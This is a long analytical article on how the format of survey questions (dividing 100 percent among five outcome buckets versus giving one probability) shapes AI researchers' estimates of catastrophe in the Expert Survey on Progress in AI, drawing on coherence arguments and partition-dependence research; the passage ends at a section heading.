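# How question format shapes expert estimates of AI outcomes: dividing 100 percent across buckets versus asking for one probability

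## Two ways to ask for the chance of an AI catastrophe

Since 2012 several research teams have surveyed AI experts on how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to end in catastrophe for humanity, mostly using two question formats. An allocation question asks the respondent to divide 100 percent among listed outcomes, which in these surveys range from extremely good to extremely bad. A direct question asks for the probability of one named event, such as human extinction. Published summaries sometimes combine answers from the two formats. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 38 percent figure comes from an allocation question, and the higher figures come from direct questions.

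The paper covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the October 2023 round, the team received responses from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those it contacted. Nearly all respondents answered a question in each format.

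### The wording in 2023

The allocation question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which by definition exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They then had to assume "that HLMI will at some point exist" and say how good or bad they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run".

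Respondents gave a percentage for each of five kinds of impact, "with probabilities adding to 100%". Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, calls these kinds buckets. The best bucket is "Extremely good", with "rapid growth in human flourishing" as its example, and the worst is "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them, from better to worse, come "On balance good", a middle bucket for impacts that are "More or less neutral", and "On balance bad".

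The direct question came at the end of the survey, in three versions. The plainest asked how likely the respondent thought it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction, or a disempowerment of humanity that is "similarly permanent and severe". Another replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a time limit, "within the next 100 years", to the plain wording. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,704 people answered the allocation question, and each version of the direct question received between 655 and 1,321 answers.

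Most respondents did answer a direct question about extinction, though some readers have inferred otherwise from those smaller numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that 95 percent answered some version of the direct question and 97 percent answered the allocation question.

### Subjective probability and coherence

Both formats collect subjective probabilities, which are numbers that express how strongly a person believes something. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance considers it as likely as drawing the only black ball from an urn of twenty balls. The estimate is not a measured frequency, because there are no past cases of HLMI to count.

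Until the outcome is known, no one can show that a single estimate of this kind is wrong, but two estimates from the same person can contradict each other. Estimates are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities in a partition, a set of outcomes that do not overlap and together cover every possibility, must add up to 100 percent. Another is that a part cannot be more probable than the whole, so extinction within the next 100 years cannot be more likely than extinction at any time.

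In an allocation question, respondents must divide 100 percent among all the listed outcomes. In a direct question, they give a probability for one outcome and have to think of the alternatives unprompted. Someone who answers 20 percent for extinction has also given 80 percent to everything else, but the question doesn't draw attention to that 80 percent.

Coherence also ties one person's answers in the two formats together. Let H stand for the arrival of HLMI and E for the event in the direct question. The probability of E is a weighted average of its chance with HLMI and its chance without:

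P(E) = P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)

A respondent might put 6 percent in the worst bucket and count any such catastrophe in a world with HLMI as an extremely bad impact of HLMI. For this person, P(E given H) is at most 6 percent. If the respondent is 90 percent sure that HLMI will arrive and sees a 1 percent chance of E without it, the direct answer should be at most 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1, or 5.5 percent. The direct answer could exceed 6 percent only if the respondent thought E was more than 6 percent likely in worlds where HLMI never arrives. Someone could think this, since a weaker AI system might destroy or disempower humanity before anyone builds HLMI, but it is a fairly specific view. For most people, the direct answer should therefore match the worst bucket or fall a little below it. In 2023, however, the average direct answers were higher.

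These rules apply to one person's answers, and comparing answers from different groups is more complicated. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a median of 10 percent for catastrophe through human inability to control AI, but only 5 percent for catastrophe from AI advances in general, which includes the narrower event. AI Impacts pointed out that different random groups had answered the two questions, so the results did not logically have to agree. That is correct for small samples, but if every respondent were coherent and the groups were large, the median for the broader event would be at least as high as the median for the narrower one, apart from sampling noise.

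### Why the mean and the median differ

Suppose that five respondents answer 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 percent. The mean (the sum divided by five) and the median (the middle answer) are both 5 percent. If the most worried respondent answers 60 instead of 10, the mean triples to 15 percent but the median stays at 5. Estimates of unlikely events are prone to this kind of skew because no answer can be below zero, while a few can be far above the median.

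The median can also be unstable. People favor round numbers, so it tends to sit on one of them and can jump to the next if the group of respondents changes slightly. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) suggested that this might explain the odd pair of medians above, because the halfway point lay close to the divide between respondents who answered 5 percent and those who answered 10 percent.

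In an allocation question, if each respondent's five percentages add up to 100, the five means do too, but the medians may not, because the middle answer for one bucket may come from a different person than the middle answer for another. In 2023 the means, from the best bucket to the worst, were 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9 percent, totaling 100. The medians were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent, totaling 75. Together, the five medians don't represent a typical researcher's opinion, because they leave 25 percent unassigned.

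### What separates the formats

The two questions of 2023 differ in at least seven respects.

| Feature | Allocation question | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | Five buckets | One event |
| Total | Answers must add up to 100 percent | No total to meet |
| Named alternatives | Four other outcomes in view | None |
| Order | From best to worst | None |
| Condition | HLMI exists at some point | None |
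| Scope of the event | An "extremely bad" overall impact, with extinction as the example | Extinction, or disempowerment that is similarly permanent and severe |
| Place in the survey | Earlier | At the end |

The two questions differ in number, total, alternatives and order, which are matters of presentation. Any of these could change the answers without changing what the respondent is estimating, which is called a framing effect. For instance, five options may pull answers toward equal shares of 20 percent. The questions also differ in condition and scope, which do change what is being estimated. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever exist has good reason to give different numbers to the two questions. So does one who considers a permanent worldwide dictatorship extremely bad but would not call it disempowerment of the human species.

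Any comparison between the formats mixes all of these features, and ESPAI's design makes it impossible to separate their effects. AI Impacts randomly assigned the three versions of the direct question, so differences between those versions can be attributed to their wording, within sampling error. But it did not randomly assign the formats. Everyone received the allocation question first, so some people may have carried their earlier number over to the direct question or deliberately moved away from it. To isolate one feature, a survey would have to change only that feature. For example, it could tell all respondents to assume that HLMI exists, then ask half of them only for the probability of an "extremely bad" impact and the other half to fill in all five buckets.

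### Where the five buckets came from

Surveys touched on the risk of an AI catastrophe long before any asked for percentages. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 computer scientists and included a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. They answered in words rather than numbers, with about half calling the risk negligible and most of the others calling it substantial.

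The five-bucket question goes back to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey that two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people and received 170 responses. The invitees were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two joint conferences on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The questionnaire used the term HLMI because Müller and Bostrom feared that established phrases such as "human-level" or "artificial general intelligence" would provoke resistance or tie the survey to one camp. Their HLMI only had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is less demanding than the later definition.

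Respondents chose a percentage for each of the five options, and the web page displayed the running total in green if it came to 100 and in red otherwise. The options matched those of the later surveys except for the worst, which read "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Müller and Bostrom reported only means for this question, though they gave both means and medians for their other forecasts, so their figure for the worst option is not directly comparable with the medians featured in later surveys.

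The first ESPAI, which Grace and four co-authors described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), kept the five steps but changed the definition of HLMI and the label of the worst bucket. HLMI now had to do every task, and do it more cheaply than people. The older label had explained "extremely bad" in brackets, but the new one, which is still in use, gives extinction only as an example, introduced by "e.g.", so respondents must decide for themselves what else belongs in the bucket.

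Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, gave the same five buckets to another sample of machine learning researchers in 2019 and early 2020. Their survey software accepted only answers that added up to 100. For new respondents, they redefined HLMI again, this time as machines that can collectively perform more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents who had taken part in 2016 saw the 2016 definition. Zhang and colleagues pooled the two groups after a test showed no significant difference between them. But the test compared an overall score that weights the buckets from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, and a shift of two or three percentage points into the worst bucket would barely change that score. AI Impacts later warned that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with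 its own because of the rewording.

When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, it returned to the 2016 definition and buckets. It also added direct questions for the first time because, Grace explained, the levels of badness in the allocation question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect". Respondents might have used the worst bucket for disasters well short of extinction, and readers could not tell from the published figure how many had. Random subsets of respondents were asked one of two versions of the direct question, which received 149 and 162 answers. The median answers were 5 and 10 percent, no lower than the 5 percent for the worst bucket. Grace concluded that people had not simply been using that bucket for lesser disasters.

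The new questions still combine extinction with another outcome, human disempowerment. AI Impacts explains in its FAQ that it included disempowerment to cover futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. It concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other kinds of catastrophe in their written comments. In 2023 AI Impacts put the direct question to everyone who reached the end of the survey, instead of only a subset, and added the version with the 100-year limit.

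## What AI researchers answered in each format

In 2023, the median answer was 5 percent both for "extremely bad", the worst bucket of the allocation question, and for the direct question in its plainest wording, about "future AI advances". The mean was 9 percent for the bucket and 16.2 percent for the direct question. AI Impacts had asked both questions in the same words in 2022, when the means were much closer.

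| | Allocation, 2022 | Allocation, 2023 | Direct, 2022 | Direct, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 559 | 2,704 | 149 | 1,321 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 14% | 9% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Standard error of the mean, in points | at most 1.5 | at most 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

In 2023, 38 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents put at least 10 percent in the worst bucket. In the direct format, the share giving at least 10 percent was 47 percent for the plain wording, 41 percent for the version with the 100-year limit and 51 percent for the version about human inability to control AI. Grace and colleagues call the direct answers "mostly consistent" with each other and close to those for the worst bucket, which is a fair description of the medians but not of the means.

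### Could the gap be chance?

The standard error measures how far a sample's mean typically differs by chance from the mean of the whole population. It equals the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) divided by the square root of the number of answers. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues give a standard deviation of 23 points for the direct question in 2023, so the standard error is 23 / √1,321, or about 0.6 points. For 2022 it is 22.1 / √149, or 1.8 points.

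The preprint shows the error of the allocation means only as bars on a chart, but an upper limit can be calculated. For answers from 0 to 100 with a mean of m, the standard deviation is largest when every answer is either 0 or 100, and it then equals √(m × (100 − m)). For a mean of 9, that is 28.6 points. Dividing by the square root of the number of responses, 2,704, gives a standard error of 0.55 points. The actual standard error must be lower because many respondents gave answers between those extremes.

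In 2023 the two means differed by 7.2 points. The same people answered both questions, so the errors in the two means are not independent, but the standard error of the difference is at most the sum of the two standard errors, about 1.2 points. The gap is six times that, so chance cannot explain it. In 2022 the means differed by only 1.7 points, less than the standard error of the direct mean alone. The formats may still have differed in 2022, because with only 149 direct answers, a true gap of 4 points could easily have produced the same result.

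Unworried people quitting before the end did not cause the 2023 gap either. The three versions of the direct question received 2,637 answers in all, 67 fewer than the allocation question. If all 67 missing people had answered 0 percent, the direct mean would have been about 15.8 percent instead of 16.2 percent.

### Who accounts for the gap

The published shares imply that at least three quarters of the gap comes from answers of 10 percent or more. In the allocation question, 58 percent of respondents gave the worst bucket at least 5 percent, and 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent. The 20 percent of respondents who gave it at least 5 but less than 10 percent contributed at least 1 point to the mean of 9, which leaves at most 8 points for the top 38 percent of respondents. That top group therefore gave the worst bucket an average of no more than 21 percent.

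In the direct format, half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less, but the mean was 16.2 percent. Answers below 10 percent contributed at most 2.8 points to that mean. At least 13.4 points came from the 47 percent of respondents who answered 10 percent or more, so their average was at least 28 percent. Answers of 10 percent or more were both more common and higher on average in the direct format than in the bucket format. They contributed at least 13.4 points to the direct mean and at most 8 to the bucket mean, which accounts for at least 5.4 points of the 7.2-point difference between the means.

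This difference doesn't appear in the overall medians, but it does in the medians of some subgroups. According to the preprint, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a median of 5 percent to the worst bucket and 10 percent in the direct format. For people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the medians were 5 and 9 percent. For graduates of North American universities, the median was 5 percent in both formats.

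Whether the formats disagree therefore depends partly on how one summarizes the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) discusses this choice for ESPAI's questions on timing. An ordinary mean barely changes with how low the low answers are. The mean of 1 and 10 percent is 5.5 percent, and if the lower answer drops to 0.1 percent, the mean is still about 5 percent. The geometric mean of the odds, an alternative that some statisticians recommend, falls from 3.2 to 1.0 percent in the same example. But a single answer of 0 percent makes the geometric mean zero, and AI Impacts mentions such entries among the answers on extinction. The geometric mean is therefore unsuitable here unless one first replaces the zeros with a small number, and the result then depends heavily on which number.

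### Why the gap is hard to reconcile

If respondents are coherent and count every such catastrophe in a world with HLMI as an extremely bad impact of HLMI, their direct answer can exceed the probability they give the worst bucket by at most the chance that HLMI never exists and a catastrophe still happens. The same limit applies to averages, so respondents in 2023 would have had to give that combination an average probability of at least 7.2 percent, which is 44 percent of their average direct answer. Coherent respondents could have produced the gap only if they thought AI short of HLMI was very dangerous, or if they put some kinds of disempowerment in a milder bucket.

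### Catastrophe from weaker AI

A machine that outperforms people at nearly everything still falls short of HLMI if it cannot fix a sink, or can do so only at a higher price than a plumber. Less capable systems could still be dangerous. Grace and colleagues found that 73 percent of the respondents they asked saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. AI could do this without reaching HLMI. Weaker AI could also take control first and develop into HLMI later. A respondent might then leave the disaster out of the worst bucket because HLMI had not caused it.

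The respondents' own forecasts seem at first to leave little probability for a future without HLMI. Adamczewski tabulates answers from respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 90 percent likely. The median was 50 years, and about 85 percent answered 100 years or less. Someone who is 90 percent sure of HLMI has only 10 percent left for all futures without it, and a 7.2 percent chance of catastrophe would account for most of that.

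But the timing question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and a catastrophe caused by weaker AI would be such a disruption. A researcher can coherently expect HLMI within decades unless such a catastrophe happens first, so the forecasts don't rule this explanation out.

For this to be true, however, respondents would on average have had to consider a catastrophe without HLMI almost as likely (at least 7.2 percent) as all extremely bad outcomes of HLMI together (9 percent, assuming HLMI exists). Some researchers may hold this view, but it would be surprising as the average for the field.

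The version with the 100-year limit does little to settle whether the answers are coherent. Its mean was 14.4 percent, still 5.4 points above the worst bucket, even though it excludes everything after the next century. That makes the answers look less coherent. But a disaster caused by weaker AI would probably come early, so the time limit would exclude little of that risk.

### Disempowerment in a milder bucket

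The worst bucket's label gives human extinction as its example, so some respondents may have reserved that bucket for extinction. They could then have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", a bucket that received 18 percent on average, which is enough to include the missing 7.2 points. Respondents who imagined humanity living comfortably under benevolent machines might have put that future in one of the good buckets.

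The direct question makes this less likely because it asks only about disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe". A respondent who considers an outcome as severe as extinction has little reason to rate it as merely bad. But people filling in a long questionnaire may not read every word closely. AI Impacts also suggests that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

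ESPAI did not ask which bucket disempowerment belongs in, but respondents to the 2023 survey did rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The scenario in which powerful AI pursues the wrong goals and leaves people with less say in decisions came next to last when Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven by extreme concern, well behind misinformation and economic inequality. So perhaps many researchers don't find a loss of control all that terrible. This evidence is weak, though, because it describes a milder loss than the direct question does, and respondents may have been unconcerned because they thought the scenario unlikely.

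The gap is harder to explain if respondents also had other disasters in mind for the worst bucket. If a third of the bucket stood for outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship run by humans, only 6 of its 9 points would be left for the event in the direct question, and the excess to explain would grow from 7.2 to 10.2 points. Grace and colleagues instead infer from the similar answers that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may have involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians are compatible with that reading, but the means don't support it, because extinction and disempowerment cannot make up most of the bucket and also be almost twice as likely as the whole bucket.

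Neither explanation easily accounts for the gap growing from 1.7 to 7.2 points between the two rounds. The wording of both questions stayed the same, so any difference in meaning should have had a similar effect in both years. The increase is a little over twice its standard error, even assuming the largest possible spread in the allocation answers and treating the means as independent, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Researchers may have become more afraid of weaker AI, since ChatGPT came out between the rounds. But they also came to expect HLMI thirteen years sooner, which leaves less time for a catastrophe before it.

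Differences in meaning between the questions probably explain only part of the gap. The rest would have to come from the questions' format or order.

### The same people, in a fixed order

Nearly everyone in 2023 answered both the allocation question and one version of the direct question, so each person's two answers can be compared. This is a stronger test than comparing averages because the rules of coherence apply to individuals.

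About 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent in the plain direct question, while 38 percent put at least 10 percent in the worst bucket. So roughly 9 percent of respondents or more must have put less than 10 percent in the bucket and then answered 10 percent or more in the direct question. The true share could be much higher, because each person who crossed the 10 percent line in the other direction cancels out one who moved up.

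Individual answers would show whether many people raised their estimate slightly or a few raised it enormously. They could also be used to test the explanation based on weaker AI. If that explanation is correct, the gap should be smaller among respondents who expect HLMI within a few years, since they leave little time for weaker AI to cause a disaster first. Respondents who gave the worst bucket 0 percent but answered the direct question with 10 percent or more would be the most puzzling.

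The anonymized data from Grace and colleagues are public, so other researchers can run these tests. In the main text of their paper, Grace and colleagues compare the formats using summary figures for the whole group. Adamczewski's reanalysis, which has open code and data, is about the timing questions.

Even a comparison of individual answers could not separate the effect of format from that of order. According to AI Impacts, the survey first mentioned human extinction on its third page, long before the direct question. If respondents stuck to their earlier number, the gap understates the effect of format. If the questions in between made people more worried, part of the gap comes from those questions rather than from format. AI Impacts could have distinguished these possibilities by asking a random half of the respondents the direct question first.

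The evidence that format affects these researchers' answers is better for the timing of HLMI, because AI Impacts assigned those question formats at random. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the analysis by Grace and colleagues put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Both groups were estimating the same event under the same assumptions, so this is a large framing effect in the strict sense. Format may not affect estimates of catastrophe as much, and any effect could go in either direction.

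Some respondents also contradicted themselves within a single question. The team discarded timing answers from 206 people, about 7 percent of those who answered such questions, because they gave lower probabilities for longer periods, even though anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. Some inconsistency between answers to the two catastrophe questions would therefore be unsurprising.

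### Why the allocation mean fell

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the worst bucket fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The fall in the mean is about three times its standard error, even assuming the largest possible spread of answers. The mean answer to the direct question rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. Few respondents answered the direct question in 2022, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. But a fall of 5 points, like the one in the allocation question, is unlikely.

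The change must have something to do with the allocation question or with who answered it, because both means should have fallen if researchers had simply become less worried about AI.

In 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six venues instead of two, which might have brought in less worried researchers. But 58 percent of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the two original venues, NeurIPS and ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. If this group had still averaged 14 percent, everyone else would have had to average about 2 percent to bring the mean down to 9, and the two groups' opinions would not have been similar.

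People who quit early may explain part of the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. Only 559 of the 738 participants in 2022 answered the allocation question, compared with 97 percent of participants in 2023. Those who left in 2022 may have found the subject far-fetched. But even if all 179 had given the worst bucket 0 percent, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6 percent, still above the 2023 figure.

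The position of the question fits the pattern better. In 2022, 559 people answered the allocation question, only slightly more than the 536 who finished the survey, which suggests that the question came late. In 2023 it apparently came on the third page, and AI Impacts reports that the order and flow of the questions changed between the two rounds. If people become more worried about AI as they work through the survey, moving the allocation question forward would lower its mean. The direct mean would stay where it was, provided that the direct question came late in both years.

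This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, much of the 7.2-point gap in 2023 was due to the order of the questions, and the small gap in 2022 is the better estimate of the format's effect.

### Earlier and later surveys

The median for the worst bucket was 5 percent in all three ESPAI rounds with published results (2016, 2022 and 2023). The median for the best bucket fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in both later rounds. Results have varied more in other surveys with the same five steps. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave "existential catastrophe" an average of 18 percent in 2012 and 2013, twice the 2023 ESPAI mean. The most cited authors in their sample gave it an average of 8 percent, so estimates can depend as much on who is asked as on the question.

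In 2019 and early 2020, Zhang and colleagues found medians of 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 percent for the five buckets, from best to worst. ESPAI's median for the worst bucket was 5 percent both before and after, so the difference more likely comes from the sample or from the easier definition of HLMI that most of Zhang's respondents saw than from a swing toward optimism and back within a few years. The easier definition describes machines that do 90 percent of paid tasks better than a typical worker, which are less threatening than machines that do everything better and more cheaply, as in ESPAI's definition.

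Karger and colleagues also asked a direct question in 2022, but about a narrower event, human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The AI experts gave a median of 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 to 10 percent, according to Grace and colleagues. That interval includes ESPAI's 5 percent, so the two surveys don't clearly disagree.

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", and that notice was still up in June 2026. Until those results appear, the 2023 round remains the latest ESPAI comparison of the two formats.

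Some other surveys of AI researchers report a share of people instead of a probability. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Such shares cannot be converted into estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, because a person might support a slowdown over a 2 percent risk or oppose one despite a 20 percent risk.

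## Why the number of options changes the answer

The direct question divides the possibilities into two, catastrophe or no catastrophe, while the allocation question divides them into five, one of which is catastrophe. Someone who knew nothing about AI might give every option the same share, which would be 50 percent in the direct question and 20 percent in the allocation question. Psychologists call this equal share, 1/n for n options, the ignorance prior.

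AI researchers know a good deal about AI, but the ignorance prior can affect informed people too. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggested that people typically start by giving each listed option an equal share, then adjust the shares toward what they believe, but not far enough. Their answers end up between their beliefs and the ignorance prior, so they change with the number of options. This tendency is called partition dependence.

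If a respondent considers an event unlikely, equal shares give a starting point that is too high in both formats, and much higher in the direct question. Partition dependence would therefore raise both answers, but it would raise the direct answer more. In 2023, the mean answer to the direct question was 7.2 points higher, which is consistent with this effect.

### The hottest day of the week

In the best-known demonstration, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some American students how likely it was that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" and others how likely it was that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday". Ties aside, these are the same event. But the "hotter" wording suggests a yes-or-no question, with an ignorance prior of 1/2, while the "hottest day" wording brings all seven days to mind, with an ignorance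 prior of 1/7, or about 14 percent.

Both groups also answered two similar questions, about a college lacrosse title and about which of thirty stocks would rise most. When the wording suggested many options, 49 percent of answers matched 1/n and 8 percent were exactly one half. In the yes-or-no group, both figures were 19 percent.

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the many-option wording simply makes any event seem less likely. They asked for the probability that the warmest day of the week would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the ignorance prior is 71 percent for someone thinking of single days and 50 percent for someone thinking of yes or no. The mean answer was 72 percent with the many-option wording and 61 percent with the yes-or-no wording, so the many-option wording raised the estimate here.

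Another experiment gave participants some evidence to use. They read part of a recommendation letter for one of 100 applicants, 10 of whom a company was going to hire. The median estimate of her chances was 40 percent when the wording suggested two outcomes, hired or not hired, and 23 percent when it suggested the whole pool of applicants. Both samples were small, since 42 people answered the weekday question and 73 answered the hiring question.

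### The 2025 replication

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated these experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. The study was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before data collection. They randomly assigned 300 participants to the yes-or-no wording and 303 to the many-option wording, and everyone answered all the questions in random order. They also updated some details, such as replacing General Motors, which had left the stock index, with IBM.

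| Event | Ignorance priors, yes-or-no / many options | Medians | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 24% / 15% | 32% / 27% |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 20% / 15% | 28% / 25% |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50% / 3% | 10% / 5% | 20% / 18% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 60% / 71% | 57% / 67% |
| The applicant gets an offer | 50% / 10% | 70% / 50% | 60% / 48% |

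All five differences are in the predicted direction, but the IBM difference is small enough to be due to chance. The lacrosse result is also uncertain, because it was statistically significant in a test based on the ranks of the answers but not in one based on the means.

Ding and Feldman's replication found no effect of wording on choices. In the 2003 experiment, participants could take a sure payment or bet that one stock would rise more than all the others. With the yes-or-no wording, 23 percent took the bet, compared with 11 percent with the many-option wording. In the replication, the shares were 21 and 24 percent, a slight difference in the opposite direction.

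Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as mixed. Of the eleven effect sizes they compared with the originals, Ding and Feldman classed one as consistent, seven as smaller and three as showing no effect. So partition dependence is probably real but weaker than the 2003 experiments suggested.

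Both failures involved stocks, and Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgments may work differently from everyday ones. A simpler possible explanation is that in the betting task they reminded everyone that the index has thirty stocks, which makes it easy to think of thirty options whatever the wording. In both groups, 41 percent of answers to the IBM question were within five points of 1/30.

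Even for the weather question, 34 percent of the yes-or-no group answered within five points of 1/7, and only 19 percent within five points of 1/2. Respondents may not use the partition that a question's wording suggests. Some AI researchers may likewise answer the direct question by comparing extinction with several other futures, which would put their ignorance prior below 50 percent.

### Does expertise help?

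Fox and Clemen ran five studies and found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes methods for eliciting probabilities, showed it. Listing an outcome can also affect answers by bringing it to mind, clarifying what it includes or hinting at what the questioner expects. Fox and Clemen concluded that these effects could not fully explain their results.

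In *Between Ignorance and Truth*, See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) controlled what participants knew by showing them sequences of objects, such as colored shapes, that appeared with different frequencies. Participants then judged how likely each attribute was. Their answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and the ignorance prior. Participants who were more confident in what they had learned generally showed less bias.

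We would expect this pattern if people start from equal shares and revise them as evidence comes in. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) presents a model in which people judge a probability by calling a few cases to mind and combining them with a starting assumption that all options are equally likely. That assumption counts for more when they have fewer cases to draw on. On this view, partition dependence can be a sensible response to thin evidence, but the result still depends on how someone else happened to divide up the possibilities.

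*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) lists other groups that have shown partition dependence, including professional forecasters, attorneys, options traders, medical professionals and auto mechanics. Market prices show it too. The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters, describes a study of four data sets in which bets on economic indicators leaned toward equal probabilities for all listed outcomes. In horse racing, bettors gave long shots a higher chance when fewer horses were running.

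None of these groups consists of AI researchers, and ESPAI has never varied the number of buckets. It is unclear how much the researchers' expertise protects them from partition dependence, since they know how AI systems work but have never observed the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity. In 2023, the medians were 4 points apart among people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but equal in the full sample. If knowledge reduced the gap, the people who had thought a lot should have shown a smaller one. Having thought about a subject isn't the same as knowing the answer, but this result does not favor partition dependence.

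In the experimental task most like filling in five buckets, members of a liberal arts college divided university financial aid among income brackets, which also form an ordered scale (*Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, 2020). Participants gave more to poorer households, but the total for households earning $75,000 or less changed dramatically depending on how the experimenters had drawn the brackets. Many participants received financial aid themselves, so they had reason to care about the subject. The size of the brackets' effect does not carry over to probabilities, because dividing money involves ideas of fairness that should not affect a forecast.

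### A model of the pull

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, proposed a simple model of the bias, in which an answer is a weighted average of the ignorance prior and the person's belief:

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × s

Here s is the belief, n is the number of options, and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull toward equal shares. At w = 0 people report exactly what they believe, and at w = 1 they ignore their beliefs and divide the total equally.

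Suppose a researcher believes the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent and has a pull of 0.2 toward an even split. A direct question has two options, so the answer is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 2, or 11.6 percent. An allocation across five options gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2, or 5.6 percent. Both answers are well above 2 percent, and the same belief produces a direct answer about twice the allocation answer.

The difference between the two answers is w × (50 − 20), or 30w points, whatever the belief. If the number of options caused the whole 7.2-point gap between the 2023 means, w would be 7.2 / 30 = 0.24. The pull would then contribute 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 points to the mean of 9 percent for the worst bucket. The remaining 4.2 points would equal 0.76 × s, making the average belief s about 5.5 percent, lower than either published mean.

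A pull of 0.24 is plausible because it falls within the range found in the replication. Ding and Feldman's two groups judged the same events, so the pull for each question is the difference between the groups' means divided by the difference between the ignorance priors. It was 0.04 for IBM, 0.08 for lacrosse, 0.15 for Sunday's weather, 0.31 for the job offer and 0.47 for the weekday question. This range is too wide to tell us what the pull should be for AI, and almost any gap between 1 and 14 points would have looked plausible.

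The estimate of 5.5 percent also depends on how much of the gap one attributes to the number of options. If the 1.7-point gap in 2022 better measures the format's effect, the pull is only about 0.06, and the same correction lowers the 2023 mean for the worst bucket from 9 to 8.3 percent.

### Where the model fails

The model can fit any two means by adjusting w and s, as long as the direct mean is higher and the gap isn't too large. Its fit to the 2023 means is therefore no evidence for it. The distribution of the answers is a real test of the model, and the model fits it badly.

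If every respondent had a pull of 0.24, even a person who considered catastrophe impossible would put 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 percent in the worst bucket. But about 42 percent of respondents put less than 5 percent there. In the direct format the minimum would be 12 percent, yet half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less.

The model also predicts that the median answer to the direct question will be 7.2 points above the median for the worst bucket, since everyone's answer would rise by the same amount. Both medians were actually 5 percent, and rounding can hide a difference of only a point or two.

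The model also doesn't easily explain the change between rounds. The pull would have had to grow from 0.06 in 2022 to 0.24 in 2023, even though the number of options was the same. This objection is weaker than the two based on the distribution because the 2022 gap is uncertain.

### A version without a minimum

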